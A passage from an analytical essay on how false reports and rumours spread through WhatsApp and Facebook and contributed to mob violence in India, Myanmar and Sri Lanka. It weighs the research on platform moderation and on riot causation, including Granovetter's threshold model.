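In *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, Banaji and Bhat, media researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE), dispute the common view that the killings were the fault of new internet users who couldn't tell a real video from a false one. Between November 2018 and August 2019, they studied how Indians received and passed on the kind of misinformation linked to mob violence. They also asked ordinary users and experts what might reduce it.

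The main finding reported in LSE's *Prejudice rather than digital illiteracy behind the spread of fake news* (2019) is that widespread prejudice against groups including Muslims and Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the Hindu hierarchy, drives the spread of these rumours. On this account, people pass on a story because it fits what they already think of a group, and they often hear the same hostility in public life and the news media. If so, teaching people to spot fake videos would help less than one might hope.

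Banaji and Bhat disclose that WhatsApp paid for the research through an award scheme. They describe the study as independent, but a finding that locates the problem in society rather than in the app suits the company. Their method, talking to people about messages, can reveal why those people found a story believable, but not how many attacks would have happened without WhatsApp.

The Rainpada case partly supports their view. A farmer from a nearby village complained to Scroll.in that nomads kept coming to beg, and another said they had got used to earning without hard work. Yet in Assam, in the north-east, a mob killed two young men from the state's largest city who had stopped to ask for directions. The BBC describes them as outsiders, not as members of a despised group, so suspicion of strangers seems to have been enough in that case.

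Inexperience probably also played some role. Only 63% of people in the region around Rainpada could read or write, and many knew WhatsApp mainly as a way to watch and share videos. But students were among those who brought the messages into the villages, so education didn't stop the forwarding.

Other critics thought both explanations missed the main problem. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that vigilante violence had become normal in India, with or without WhatsApp. Swaraj Barooah, a director at an Indian internet policy organisation, asked in the Business Standard article whether the attacks would have been acceptable if the rumours had been true. Correcting a rumour might save the person accused, but it doesn't challenge the idea that a crowd may punish a real offender.

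### What kinds of images circulated?

Garimella and Eckles (2020), in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, tried to measure how much of what people shared was false. They collected images from many political WhatsApp groups in India around the 2019 national election, then labelled a random sample and a sample of the most popular images.

In the peer-reviewed version of *Images and misinformation in political groups*, about 10% of shared images were known misinformation. The Quint had earlier reported nearly 13% from the same project. The 10% figure is probably an underestimate, since it excludes any false images that fact-checkers never saw.

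Most of the false images were old or unrelated pictures taken out of context, altered photographs, or memes (here, pictures with a false claim written on them). The miscaptioned Syrian photograph is a typical example of the first type.

The study covered public groups, but the videos that frightened people around Rainpada came through private groups of villagers and relatives, where the proportion of false images could have been higher or lower. The proportion is also a poor measure of danger. WhatsApp pointed out in 2018 that most groups had fewer than ten members and nine in ten messages went from one person to another, but a single video in a village group could reach the whole village by word of mouth.

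### What WhatsApp couldn't see

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipients' phones can unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers pass messages along without being able to read them, so the company couldn't search for the Syrian photograph, delete it from every group or attach a correction to it. The police couldn't search private messages either. Officers in Hajiganj could find the boy's post about the Quran because it was on Facebook, but to find one in a private WhatsApp group, they would have needed a member to show it to them.

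The police in Dhule said they had spent a month and a half telling people, through messages and newspaper notices, that there were no kidnapping gangs. But they could not tell which groups had received the videos or whether the denials had reached those groups.

After Rainpada, the Indian government demanded that WhatsApp make messages traceable to whoever first sent them. The information technology minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, said it "does not need rocket science to locate a message". He later said the government wanted senders' identities and locations, not the contents of messages. WhatsApp replied that traceability would undermine encryption and expose private conversations to serious misuse. Tracing might have helped the police find whoever edited the Karachi film, but it would have come too late for the victims. It could also have led the police to many frightened parents who forwarded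 the film in good faith.

In July 2018 WhatsApp added a "forwarded" label to messages and limited forwarding in India to five chats at a time. BuzzFeed News checked the phones of a dozen young people near Rainpada and found the latest version on only one, because people there copied apps from each other instead of downloading them. Attacks also continued elsewhere, with a database cited by Scroll.in recording eight attacks and five deaths in the state of Bihar in August 2019 alone.

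Barooah suggested a check that would run on the user's phone. WhatsApp would distribute a list of hashes, short codes computed from the contents of reported files. Each phone could compare an incoming video with the list and warn its owner, without revealing the video to the company. This might have worked well on the Syrian and Karachi videos, which circulated for months. It would do much less against a new picture of a burning shrine in the first few hours, when nobody had reported it yet. A generator can also produce a slightly different picture each time.

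## What happened in Myanmar and Sri Lanka?

Myanmar and Sri Lanka both have Buddhist majorities and Muslim minorities, and in both countries rumours about Muslims preceded riots. Facebook could read nearly everything people posted on it there, unlike WhatsApp, which couldn't read the messages that frightened people around Rainpada. But for years Facebook employed almost nobody who understood Burmese or Sinhala.

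Crowds attacked mosques in most of these riots, but the rumours were usually about something other than desecration, such as rape, doctored food or a planned attack. Damage to a sacred site helped cause the violence only in Mandalay in 1997 and, less directly, in Sri Lanka in 2019.

### Mandalay, 1997

The Mahamuni Buddha is a revered bronze statue that a king brought to Mandalay, Myanmar's second city, in 1784. In March 1997, renovation work by the military government left a large hole in the statue. Many people assumed the generals were looking for a legendary ruby that was supposed to guarantee victory in war.

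A rumour also spread that Muslims had sexually assaulted a Buddhist girl. On the afternoon of 16 March, a crowd of 1,000 to 1,500 monks and others set out, shouting anti-Muslim slogans. They attacked mosques first, then nearby Muslim shops and vehicles, and burned religious books.

Nobody seems to have blamed Muslims for the hole in the statue. The government was the obvious suspect, but it had soldiers, and the assault rumour probably turned the crowd's anger towards Muslims, who were much easier to attack. Images Asia's *Report on the Situation for Muslims in Burma* notes that the authorities took no decisive action to stop the violence, and that many people suspected them of starting it as a distraction. Their inaction is weak evidence that they planned the violence, but they did have a reason to redirect public anger, because people were accusing them of robbing a Buddha statue.

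All this happened without social media, and monks didn't always side with the attackers. When anti-Muslim violence spread from the town of Taungoo in 2001, monks in Mandalay seem to have actively helped protect the mosques, according to Human Rights Watch.

### The teashop accusation, 2014

Phones became affordable in Myanmar in 2014. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020) reports that a SIM card cost about $200 at the start of that year and about $1.50 after two foreign operators arrived. Phones came with the Facebook app installed, and Facebook was the only part of the internet that many people used.

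At the start of July 2014, a story on Thit Htoo Lwin, a popular Burmese news blog, accused the Muslim owners of a Mandalay teashop of raping a Buddhist employee. New Mandala's *Rumour, religion and riots in Mandalay* quotes an online version that called them "wealthy Bengali-Muslim brothers" who used their teashops as cover for drug trafficking. That version also gave a date for the alleged rape and named the traffic lights where police had supposedly found the victim. These details could have made the story look verified, though few readers in Mandalay could have checked them.

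The blog deleted the story, but it was already spreading on Facebook, according to Global Voices' *Blocking Facebook* (2014). One person who posted the accusation was Wirathu, a monk who had spent almost a decade in jail for anti-Muslim sermons. He was a leader of 969, a movement that portrayed Muslims as a threat to Buddhism. The accusation did not involve a sacred site but, according to Human Rights Watch (2014), he and other activist monks were already angry over an official dispute about a monastery.

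On the night of 1 July, hundreds of people, some carrying knives and sticks, attacked the teashop. A police colonel told Radio Free Asia that five people were hurt (*Anti-muslim riots turn deadly in Myanmar's Mandalay city*). AsiaNews (2014) reported that groups on motorcycles then threw stones at mosques and Muslim shops, and that attackers killed a Muslim man at dawn on his way to prayers. A Buddhist man also died. On 4 July, the day of a victim's funeral, a mob burned a religious school while police stood by, according to Muslims cited in *Sixteen arrested in wake of fresh Myanmar violence* (2014).

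Police concluded that somebody had paid the woman to invent the rape, according to The Financial Express' *False rape claim behind latest religious clashes in Myanmar* (2014). Frontier Myanmar's *Finally, a reprimand for Ma Ba Tha* says two brothers who ran a competing business devised the scheme to ruin the teashop. Five people received long prison sentences. The apparent religious outrage seems to have started as a private grudge, as with the planted pages in Jaranwala. Wirathu insisted that he posted only "verified information".

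During the riot, the government tried to ask Facebook for help but couldn't reach anyone. A businessman spent a night phoning the company's US offices on the government's behalf. Officials then blocked Facebook in Mandalay, and by morning the businessman had five or six emails from Facebook staff asking why the site was down.

Zaw Htay, an official in the president's office, says the block stopped the clashes. That's hard to check, because police were also on the streets, and an angry funeral crowd can gather without Facebook. The Diplomat's *The Meaning of the Mandalay Riots in Myanmar* (2014) asked whether the authorities would one day use the same measure against anti-government protests, which the army did after the coup of February 2021.

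### Two warnings for the same day, 2017

In early September 2017 two chain messages spread across Myanmar on Facebook Messenger. In Rio's rough translations, one warned Buddhists that "the Kalar", a slur for Muslims of South Asian descent, would launch a jihad on Monday 11 September, and that the army had already issued an order to get ready with guns. The other warned Muslims that nationalists and Ma Ba Tha, a larger Buddhist organisation that grew out of 969, would launch an anti-Muslim campaign in Yangon on the same day. Each included a request to forward it.

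Neither message mentioned a holy place or called for an attack, and a kind and cautious person might well have passed one on. The two messages were dangerous together because, if Buddhists and Muslims both arm themselves and gather on the same date for protection, each group sees the other doing roughly what the message predicted. The forged letter that reached Kabalan in 1929 also gave a day for the fighting, but it was addressed to only one side.

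Rio says that local organisations suspect the military of sending the messages. Many people received them from accounts they didn't know, and the army stood to benefit from Buddhist fear of Muslims that month. This evidence is circumstantial; the suspicion may be right, but nobody has proved it.

In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the case as an example of the company's effectiveness. He told the news site Vox that "our systems detect that that's going on" and that Facebook had stopped the messages. Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) replied in an open letter that "We believe your system, in this case, was us". They had found the messages themselves and emailed Facebook on 9 September, after the messages had circulated for three days.

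Messenger had no button for reporting a message. The organisations knew of no Burmese-speaking Facebook employee they could call, and relied on one person who spoke English confidently and had the right contacts. More than four days passed before the matter reached Zuckerberg. The letter reports at least three violent incidents but no bloodshed, and credits local peace-building and interfaith groups with preventing it.

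Facebook apologised for not making clear who had first reported the messages, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Groups in Myanmar fire back at Zuckerberg*. BuzzFeed noted that Zuckerberg hadn't explained what the "systems" were or how they stopped a message.

Messenger didn't encrypt chats end to end by default in 2017, so Facebook could in principle have searched for identical copies of two short texts. The letter said Facebook's engineers should be able to detect duplicate posts, but that nobody had seen this happen.

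### The army's campaign against the Rohingya

While the chain messages circulated, the army was driving the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of Rakhine State in the west. An armed Rohingya group had attacked on 25 August 2017, and security forces responded with killings, rape and mass arson, which Human Rights Watch calls ethnic cleansing. Rio estimates that nearly a million people fled to Bangladesh after the military operations of 2016 and 2017.

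No theory about rumours explains this, because an army already has officers, weapons and a plan. It doesn't need a false report to bring it together, as a crowd might.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) examined hate speech as well as the army's conduct. The mission recommended that an international tribunal investigate and prosecute named generals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It also found that social media had played a "significant" role. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and said the company's response had been "slow and ineffective", though it had improved in recent months (Euronews, 2018). The mission did not say how much violence the posts had caused, but called for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

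Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, which consulted about 60 people. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) agrees that Facebook had become "a useful platform" for people trying to incite violence. But it says the relationship between posts and offline harm "is not fully understood". It also says Facebook's link to human rights violations in Myanmar "should not be overestimated", because overestimating it could distract attention from the government and the army.

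Facebook paid for the assessment, though BSR kept editorial control. The clearest admission came in Facebook's covering post, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, where Warofka (2018) wrote that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) found the BSR report anodyne and suggested that the covering post may explain why newspapers had read the report as a confession. That seems fair, because BSR says its list of impacts and its recommendations concern the future rather than the past.

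Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* goes much further, concluding that the algorithms of Meta, Facebook's parent company, actively promoted content that incited violence against the Rohingya, and that Meta "substantially contributed" to the harm they suffered.

Rio takes a position between BSR and Amnesty. She thinks it's difficult to connect what happened in Rakhine to particular posts, but she says years of propaganda by the army and Ma Ba Tha "undoubtedly" made the campaign easier. Her evidence is that public opinion overwhelmingly supported the army. Her claim is plausible, but this evidence can't separate Facebook's contribution from that of sermons, pamphlets and DVDs, which Rio says had carried the same groups' propaganda for many years. In August 2017 about 18 million of Myanmar's 53 million people used Facebook.

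### Why Facebook missed so much in Burmese

Facebook hired its first Burmese-language moderator in 2013 and had four in 2015, according to Rio. By August 2018 the company reported 60 for about 20 million users, or one for every 330,000 users. Warofka put the number at 99 that November.

Rio also looked at how the company recruited. One advertisement for a Myanmar specialist listed Burmese as an "ideal" skill rather than essential. A contractor wanted reviewers with the right to work in Ireland, which favoured emigrants, many of whom had left Myanmar before Facebook became common there.

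Facebook's software didn't make up for the shortage of human reviewers, partly because of how phones in Myanmar stored text. Most used a system called Zawgyi instead of Unicode, the international standard. The two systems assign different codes to the same letters, so the same Burmese sentence could reach Facebook's software in two forms.

In May 2017 Facebook removed large numbers of posts containing the word "kalar", including posts that mentioned chickpeas (*kalar pae*) or chairs (*kalar htine*). Four months later, both chain messages contained the word and still went through. Either the filter didn't cover private messages or Facebook had already withdrawn it. A company that screens prompts for an image generator could likewise block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones in any language its staff don't speak.

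In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook's systems found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, the figure was 63%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the percentage leaves out hate speech that Facebook didn't remove. Human Rights Myanmar later tested the platform directly and reported in *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* that Facebook deleted just over half of the posts serious enough for international law to permit or require restrictions. More than half of those posts targeted the Rohingya.

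Facebook often removed posts too late to limit their effect. Rio says removal usually took more than 48 hours. In early 2016, Wirathu's account carried a six-minute video re-enacting the rape and murder of a Buddhist woman, whose death in 2012 had set off a wave of violence. The video had over 120,000 views before Facebook took it down, and people then uploaded it again. Wirathu also returned under new profiles at least twice before Facebook banned him permanently in January 2018.

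Most of the local people BSR asked worried more about dangerous posts than about excessive removal. One said, "I'm dealing with scenarios where lives are at risk." In August 2018, Facebook banned the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's army and 19 other people and organisations. That year it also began removing false claims that could contribute to imminent violence, instead of only making them less prominent.

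### Sterilisation pills and a killing in Sri Lanka, 2018

Most Sri Lankans are Sinhalese, and most Sinhalese are Buddhist. Hostility to the country's Muslims had been building before 2018. Amnesty International's *From Burning Houses to Burning Bodies* (2021) treats 2013 as the turning point and covers anti-Muslim violence in Aluthgama in 2014 and Ginthota in 2017.

According to Fortune (2018), a false story appeared on Facebook in early 2018 that police in Ampara, a town in eastern Sri Lanka, had seized 23,000 sterilisation pills from a Muslim pharmacist. On 26 February a mob there confronted A.L. Farsith, a Muslim restaurant owner, and accused him of putting such pills in his customers' food, and somebody filmed him agreeing that he had.

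He later said in an interview in Sunday Observer's *Tension in Ampara after fake ‘sterilization pills’ controversy* (2018) that his Sinhala was poor and he had never heard the word for the pills. "I was afraid for my life, so I just nodded and said yes," he said. The mob wounded at least five people and damaged a mosque, shops and vehicles, according to RESURJ's *Ampara Clashes*. The mob targeted the mosque even though it had nothing to do with the accusation.

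Farsith did nod, so checking the video for alterations would have helped no more than with the Karachi film. Viewers needed to know that he was frightened and didn't understand the question. The mob had in effect produced its own evidence, which then spread across the country as a confession.

On 7 March the World Health Organization and the UN's population agency said that no known pill can make a person permanently sterile (UNFPA 2018). This correction was better than most because it ruled out every version of the story and didn't require anyone to trust the restaurant owner or the police. But it came nine days after the attack in Ampara, when a larger riot was already under way.

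That riot began around Digana, in the central Kandy District, after a Sinhalese man died. Some young Muslims had attacked him following a traffic dispute. Facebook's *Sri Lanka Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2020) wrongly gives this attack as the trigger for the violence in Ampara. In the first week of March, mobs of mostly Sinhalese Buddhists burned mosques and Muslim homes and shops. Facebook counts two deaths and ten injuries. The government declared a state of emergency and blocked Facebook and WhatsApp from 7 to 15 March.

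A true report of a killing triggered the Digana riot, but the killing didn't justify treating every Muslim in the district as responsible. Freedom House says disinformation and rumours played a "pivotal role" in both places. That may be too strong for Digana, because the killing alone could have been enough to start a riot in such a tense region. Counterpoint's *Facebook Attempts to Mitigate Misuse of Its Platform* (2020) says more cautiously that the restaurant video had raised tensions beforehand.

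Jeyaraj, in *How the Wanda Pethi canard fomented 2018 anti-Muslim violence*, thinks that Ampara was in one sense the more dangerous case, although the damage was far smaller, because people justified the attack with a story about secret sterilisation. A court can punish the particular culprits in a killing, but a story like this makes every Muslim cook a suspect, and nobody can point to a moment when the danger has passed.

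### What Facebook conceded about Sri Lanka

Facebook commissioned a second assessment from the consultancy Article One, which visited Sri Lanka in August and September 2018. *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018) finds that the platform contributed to the spread of rumours and hate speech, which "may have led to" violence. Article One says Facebook's staff had limited knowledge of the language and culture, and failed to promptly remove posts that broke the company's own rules. It adds that algorithms designed to maximise engagement, since phased out, may have made things worse.

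Most of the local organisations Article One interviewed said they had been trying to warn Facebook, in some cases since 2009. They described the company as largely unresponsive until the Sri Lankan government blocked Facebook in March 2018. Officials said at the time that Facebook had "only two resource persons" to review posts in Sinhala, according to NDTV. By September 2018, the company had added 57 moderators for Sri Lanka.

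Facebook published the summary in May 2020, more than a year and a half after the fieldwork. The South China Morning Post reports that the company admitted it had lacked significant staff for the country and apologised for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted". Facebook turned down one recommendation, to build an AI system that predicts when online hate will lead to violence, because it might be beyond what anybody knew how to do.

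More Sinhala-speaking moderators would have helped with some posts more than others. One of Article One's examples is a post calling for the killing of all Muslims, including infants, which anyone who could read it would have known to remove. The video of Farsith is a harder case, because a fluent moderator would have heard him confess and might have seen no reason to remove it.

### "1 day u will cry", 2019

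On Easter Sunday, 21 April 2019, Islamist suicide bombers attacked three churches and three hotels in Sri Lanka and killed more than 250 people. Three weeks later, people in the largely Catholic town of Chilaw saw a Facebook comment by a Muslim shopkeeper: "Don't laugh more, 1 day u will cry."

According to Global Voices' *Anti-Muslim attacks stoke tensions and incite fear amongst mourning Sri Lankans* (2019), people reportedly took this as a warning of another attack. Crowds turned on Muslims in the town, and within hours the violence spread through the North Western Province and into Gampaha district, despite a curfew and the presence of security forces.

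The reports of attacks on sacred sites that contributed to this riot were true. Bombers had attacked churches, so people read a clumsy sentence as a threat. A month earlier, they would probably have taken it for part of an ordinary online quarrel.

By then Facebook had hired its Sinhala moderators and had a rule against false claims that could lead to violence. Neither helped much, because the comment was in English and contained no factual claim to check. The government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and several other platforms on 13 May, after the violence had reached other districts.

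## Does the false report cause the violence?

A false report causes a riot, in the ordinary sense, if without it the riot would not have happened, would have come later, or would have done less damage. Since nobody can observe what would have happened in Ramu in September 2012 without the forged screenshot, scholars compare riots with each other, violent towns with quiet ones, and weeks when Facebook worked with weeks when it didn't. Much of their disagreement is about what else must be present for a report to do harm, and whether somebody who wanted a riot would simply have found another report.

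### A reason to attack

The political scientist Donald Horowitz examined about 150 episodes of ethnic violence in some 50 countries, along with about 50 places where a riot might have broken out but didn't. USIP's *Lethal Ethnic Riots* (2003), which summarises talks by Horowitz and fellow political scientist Ashutosh Varshney, lists Horowitz's four conditions for a riot: the two groups are already hostile, an event enrages one of them, its members feel that killing is justified, and they expect little resistance.

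False reports mainly affect whether rioters feel justified. Horowitz found that rumours of aggression by the targeted group are "nearly universal" before deadly riots. He argues that rioters think they are responding to an attack, so they have to believe that one has happened or is coming. Many of these rumours accuse the targeted group of roughly what the crowd itself is about to do. In Sri Lanka people heard that a Tamil army was on its way south, and in northern Nigeria that an Ibo army was on its way north, though neither army existed.

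A report can coordinate people as well as justify what they do. Within a few hours, a story about a named shrine gives thousands of strangers the same grievance and an obvious place to gather.

Horowitz also says that deadly riots tend not to grow out of private quarrels. I think two earlier cases support this, even though the planted pages in Jaranwala and the rape accusation in Mandalay both began as private grudges. In each case, a crowd took up the grudge only after the person who held it had disguised it as an offence against a whole religion.

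Other cases fit less well. Horowitz defines these riots as lethal attacks on civilians, but nobody died in Ramu, Nasirnagar or Jaranwala, where crowds burned buildings. He also said he knew of no riot that killed more rioters than targets, but most of the dead in Bangladesh in 2021 were rioters. The police shot them, so their deaths don't refute him, but these cases suggest that his findings cover only some of the violence that follows reports of desecration.

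Terry Ann Knopf, who wrote a book on rumours and race riots, denies that rumours are a cause at all. During the 1965 riots in Watts, Los Angeles, black residents heard that 2,000 white men were coming, while white suburbanites heard that black rioters had machine guns. Knopf told CityLab (2015) that such rumours are "a symptom of all the underlying causes we know about". But a rumour can be both a symptom and a cause, since people may believe it because of old stereotypes and it may still determine when they go out and whose street they go to.

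### Riot specialists

Horowitz also found, according to the publisher's summary of his book, that deliberate organisation plays a "surprisingly limited role" in deadly riots. The political scientist Paul Brass argues almost the opposite about the Indian towns he studied. He says that towns where riots recur have an "institutionalised riot system", a loose network of people who know how to produce them. *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India* describes two of the roles in this network. "Fire tenders" keep tensions alive between riots through provocative acts, and "conversion specialists" address the crowd and signal if and when the violence should start.

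Brass's main evidence comes from fieldwork. *Development of an Institutionalised Riot System in Meerut City, 1961 to 1982* reconstructs two riots in Meerut, a city in northern India. In October 1961, Muslim students at a university in Aligarh, a city in the same state, beat up a Hindu student called Iqbal Singh. According to a Muslim lawyer whom Brass interviewed, Singh then went to Meerut, where his father ran the central police station, and led a procession of 100 to 150 people towards a Muslim college. The lawyer said he saw a newspaper publisher, politicians and police officers walking with it. A larger procession set out the next day, and Muslims came out of their lanes with sticks and short spears to stop it. Police charged the Muslims but not the procession, and a riot began in which at least 13 people died.

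Those Muslims came out in response to a true report that a hostile procession was coming. But the lawyer was recalling events from 22 years earlier, and *The Times of India* had reported that Singh was in custody in Aligarh. Brass guesses that Singh might have been released quickly.

The 1982 riot began with a dispute over a site that may or may not have been sacred. People variously described it to Brass as a temple, a Muslim tomb, a drinking well, and a spot beside a latrine. He believes somebody fabricated the dispute. On 6 September an unknown killer murdered a Hindu priest, and Hindu nationalist groups turned a neighbourhood quarrel into a citywide one. A magistrate ruled that the site was neither a temple nor a tomb and had it locked. Traders shut their shops in protest, and a judge overturned the site's closure. Within about a week of a victory procession, attackers had killed some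 30 people in and around one building.

Brass warns against searching for the one event that set off a riot, because the search distracts from the people who were preparing it. On this view, a false report helps organisers prepare a riot and gives them an excuse afterwards. Nasirnagar fits this view well, because the café owner there used printed copies and a hired loudspeaker to gather a crowd. Rainpada fits much less well, because nobody has identified an organiser behind the killing of five travellers there.

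Even if a false report is only a tool for organisers, it still has to bring people out. The café owner at least thought the picture would, because he went to considerable trouble to distribute it. It is harder to tell whether he could have managed without it. If organisers in Meerut could use a site that some residents called a well, removing any one picture would often achieve little, because they would find something else. It might still delay the organisers, which matters if they want a riot before an election or during a festival.

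Brass's account has two problems. First, he infers motive partly from who benefited. Between the elections of 1957 and 1962, the governing Congress party's share of the vote in Meerut city fell from 51% to 32%, while the Hindu nationalist Jan Sangh's rose from 4% to 26%. Brass admits that this doesn't prove that the Jan Sangh planned anything, and a party can gain from a riot it didn't start. Second, the theory is hard to test. Brass says that Meerut's riot system was merely dormant in 2004, after more than a decade without a major riot. If both riots and quiet years are consistent with a riot system, we need some other way to tell whether a town has one.

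Brass describes the specialists' control as partial. In a passage quoted on the Cato Institute's website, he compares riots to "dramatic productions in which the directors are not in complete control", with some of the cast paid and others there for loot or fun. A false report may therefore matter more than his warnings about triggers suggest, because the unpaid members of the crowd need some reason to come.

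### Whether the police have orders to stop it

Some Indian state governments tell their officials to do everything they can to prevent riots, while others fail to protect minorities or even incite violence against them. Wilkinson (2009), in *The Electoral Incentives for Hindu-Muslim Violence*, argues that a government that needs minority votes, directly or through its allies, will order the police to stop a riot, while one that doesn't may let it continue. In *Votes and Violence*, he tests this with data on Hindu-Muslim riots and finds that electoral factors account for most of the differences between states. He uses the same argument to explain why Gujarat, in western India, had riots in 2002 and many other states did not.

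Dhattiwala and Biggs found a similar pattern at a smaller scale when they compared 216 towns and rural areas in Gujarat during the violence of 2002, which killed at least a thousand Muslims. Killing was most likely where the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) faced the closest electoral competition. It was less likely where the party was weak, and less likely still where it was strong. At the next election the BJP's vote rose most in the districts with the worst violence, and police chiefs in those districts were more likely to be promoted. Everybody in Gujarat had heard the news from the same few days, so differences in what they had heard can't easily explain this pattern.

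This theory's claim about police fits almost every earlier case, including Hebron, Islamabad and Cumilla, where the police were too few or too slow. The calm that followed the tear gas in Jaranwala is weaker evidence, because by evening the crowd may have had few churches left to attack. The claim about elections applies less widely, because the British in 1929 and Myanmar's generals in 1997 did not depend on voters.

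Policing explains how large a riot becomes better than it explains why the riot starts. A weak police force doesn't create a crowd, and most towns with too few police are quiet on most days. Horowitz largely agrees that policing matters, since low risk to rioters is one of his four conditions. He thinks rioters judge that risk accurately and that governments can deter them by raising it.

### Neighbours who can contradict the story

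An estimated 200 to 300 million people in India watched the demolition of the Babri mosque on television in 1992. Riots followed in some cities but not in others. The desecration was real and the pictures were the same everywhere, so the difference must come from the cities themselves.

Varshney studied why some cities had communal violence and others didn't by pairing cities with similar proportions of Hindus and Muslims. According to USIP, he compared three violent cities, Ahmedabad, Aligarh and Hyderabad, with three peaceful ones, Surat, Calicut and Lucknow. The best predictor of peace was whether Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same trade unions, professional bodies and political parties. These organisations had a lot to lose from a split, and their members stopped rumours and put pressure on violent groups. Everyday contact, such as sharing meals and letting children play together,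 also helped, but politicians and gangs could disrupt it more easily.

Shared membership of organisations such as unions might cause peace or result from it. Varshney uses Ahmedabad to argue that it causes peace. Strong mixed organisations kept the city quiet during the partition of India in 1947, but they later declined for reasons unrelated to religion. In 1969 a rumour spread there that a Muslim had killed a cow, and 633 people died in five days. On this account, the rumour mattered because nobody was left to stop it. In Bhiwandi, another riot-prone town, residents set up mixed neighbourhood groups to work on sanitation and electricity, and the town stayed free of riots through the violence of 1990–93.

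Horowitz pointed out that Lucknow and Calicut also differ from the violent cities in their other social divisions. Lucknow's Muslims are divided between Sunnis and Shias, while Calicut has caste divisions and a large Christian community. These divisions may make it harder to start a riot between Hindus and Muslims. Varshney replied that Bhiwandi had overcome a serious split between Hindus and Muslims, which is a good answer but rests on one town.

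Brass is much harsher, and calls money spent on civic ties "a pure diversion". He cites Meerut, where a traders' association and a bar association both joined the protest over the disputed site in 1982. Hindus dominated both associations, and the Muslim lawyers he interviewed had boycotted the bar's meeting. Varshney could fairly reply that such associations were never a strong link between the communities, but that reply risks judging which associations were strong only after seeing which ones withstood the conflict.

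The earlier cases suggest that ties between neighbours do little to protect strangers or to restrain them. Nobody in Rainpada could vouch for the five travellers, and many of the attackers in Cumilla were outsiders. In Hebron, such ties saved some people but couldn't stop the massacre.

Much of the statistical work on Indian riots also relies on the same newspaper, *The Times of India*. Varshney and Wilkinson compiled their dataset from it, and Dhattiwala and Biggs used it as well. Brass found its reports on the 1961 riot fragmentary and full of errors. For the 1982 violence in Meerut, Varshney and Wilkinson's dataset has 42 deaths, against an unofficial estimate of 85. Comparisons between cities would still hold if the newspaper undercounted by about half everywhere, but they might not if it covered some cities better than others.

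### A hundred people in a square

All four explanations are about what people want, fear or expect. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that two crowds with almost identical wishes can behave completely differently. He gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Somebody with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while somebody with a threshold of 90 joins only after 90 others have, perhaps because they would lose their job if arrested.

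Each person in a hypothetical crowd of 100 has a threshold, which is the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. A reporter would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as law-abiding people watching a vandal, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

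In general, if r(t) is the proportion of people rioting at time t and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The result can be just as sensitive with more realistic crowds. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the riot stops at about four people when the standard deviation is 12, but grows to almost 100 when it is 13.

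A vivid picture of a burning shrine could change the outcome in at least two ways. It could lower people's thresholds by making them angrier or more certain that they are in the right, or it could make several people act at once without waiting to see what others do. The table shows both effects in the crowd where only one person acted.

| Crowd | Rioters, round by round | Final number |
|---|---|---|
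| Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 1, 2, 3, 4 … | 100 |
| Thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| The second crowd, after a picture lowers every threshold by one | 1, 3, 5, 7 … | 100 |
| The second crowd, after a picture makes one extra person (threshold 50) act at once | 2, 4, 6, 8 … | 100 |
| Everybody's threshold is 20 or more, and a picture lowers each by five | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic is not evidence for this hypothesis about pictures. The last row matters as much as the others because the same picture that provokes one crowd has no effect on another. We therefore shouldn't expect each image to cause a fixed amount of violence.

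Thresholds may also apply to belief. Granovetter notes that some people pass on a rumour after hearing it once, while others need to hear it from several people first. With a convincing picture, one report might be enough for the second group. Repeated forwarding might also get them to their threshold, if they receive the same video from three cousins and count it as three reports.

A picture of desecration could also discourage violence. *The Power of Whispers*, by Chen, Lu and Suen, models rumours about how strong a government is. In the model, a rumour can mobilise more people if they can discuss whether it is true, as they can in a group chat, but an extreme rumour can discourage them from acting. The model is about revolutions, though, and a crowd attacking a minority usually has less to fear than one attacking a government.

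Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that Granovetter didn't test his model on real crowds. They also show that the model's extreme sensitivity depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. In their version, a person whose threshold is T joins with probability 1/(1 + e^(m(T−L))), where L is the percentage already rioting and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2 and one rioter out of 100, a person with threshold 2 has about a 45% chance of joining, and a person with threshold 10 has about 14%. With so many people having a chance of joining, somebody probably will, even if no one's threshold has been reached, and the unpredictability largely disappears. If real people are this inconsistent, one person's exact threshold matters less, and so, probably, does a picture that shifts it only slightly.

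### The rumours that led to nothing

If rumours are "nearly universal" before riots, how strongly that suggests they cause riots depends on how common rumours are when there is no riot. In an invented example, a period covers 10,000 town-weeks (one town for one week) and 100 riots, 95 of which followed a rumour.

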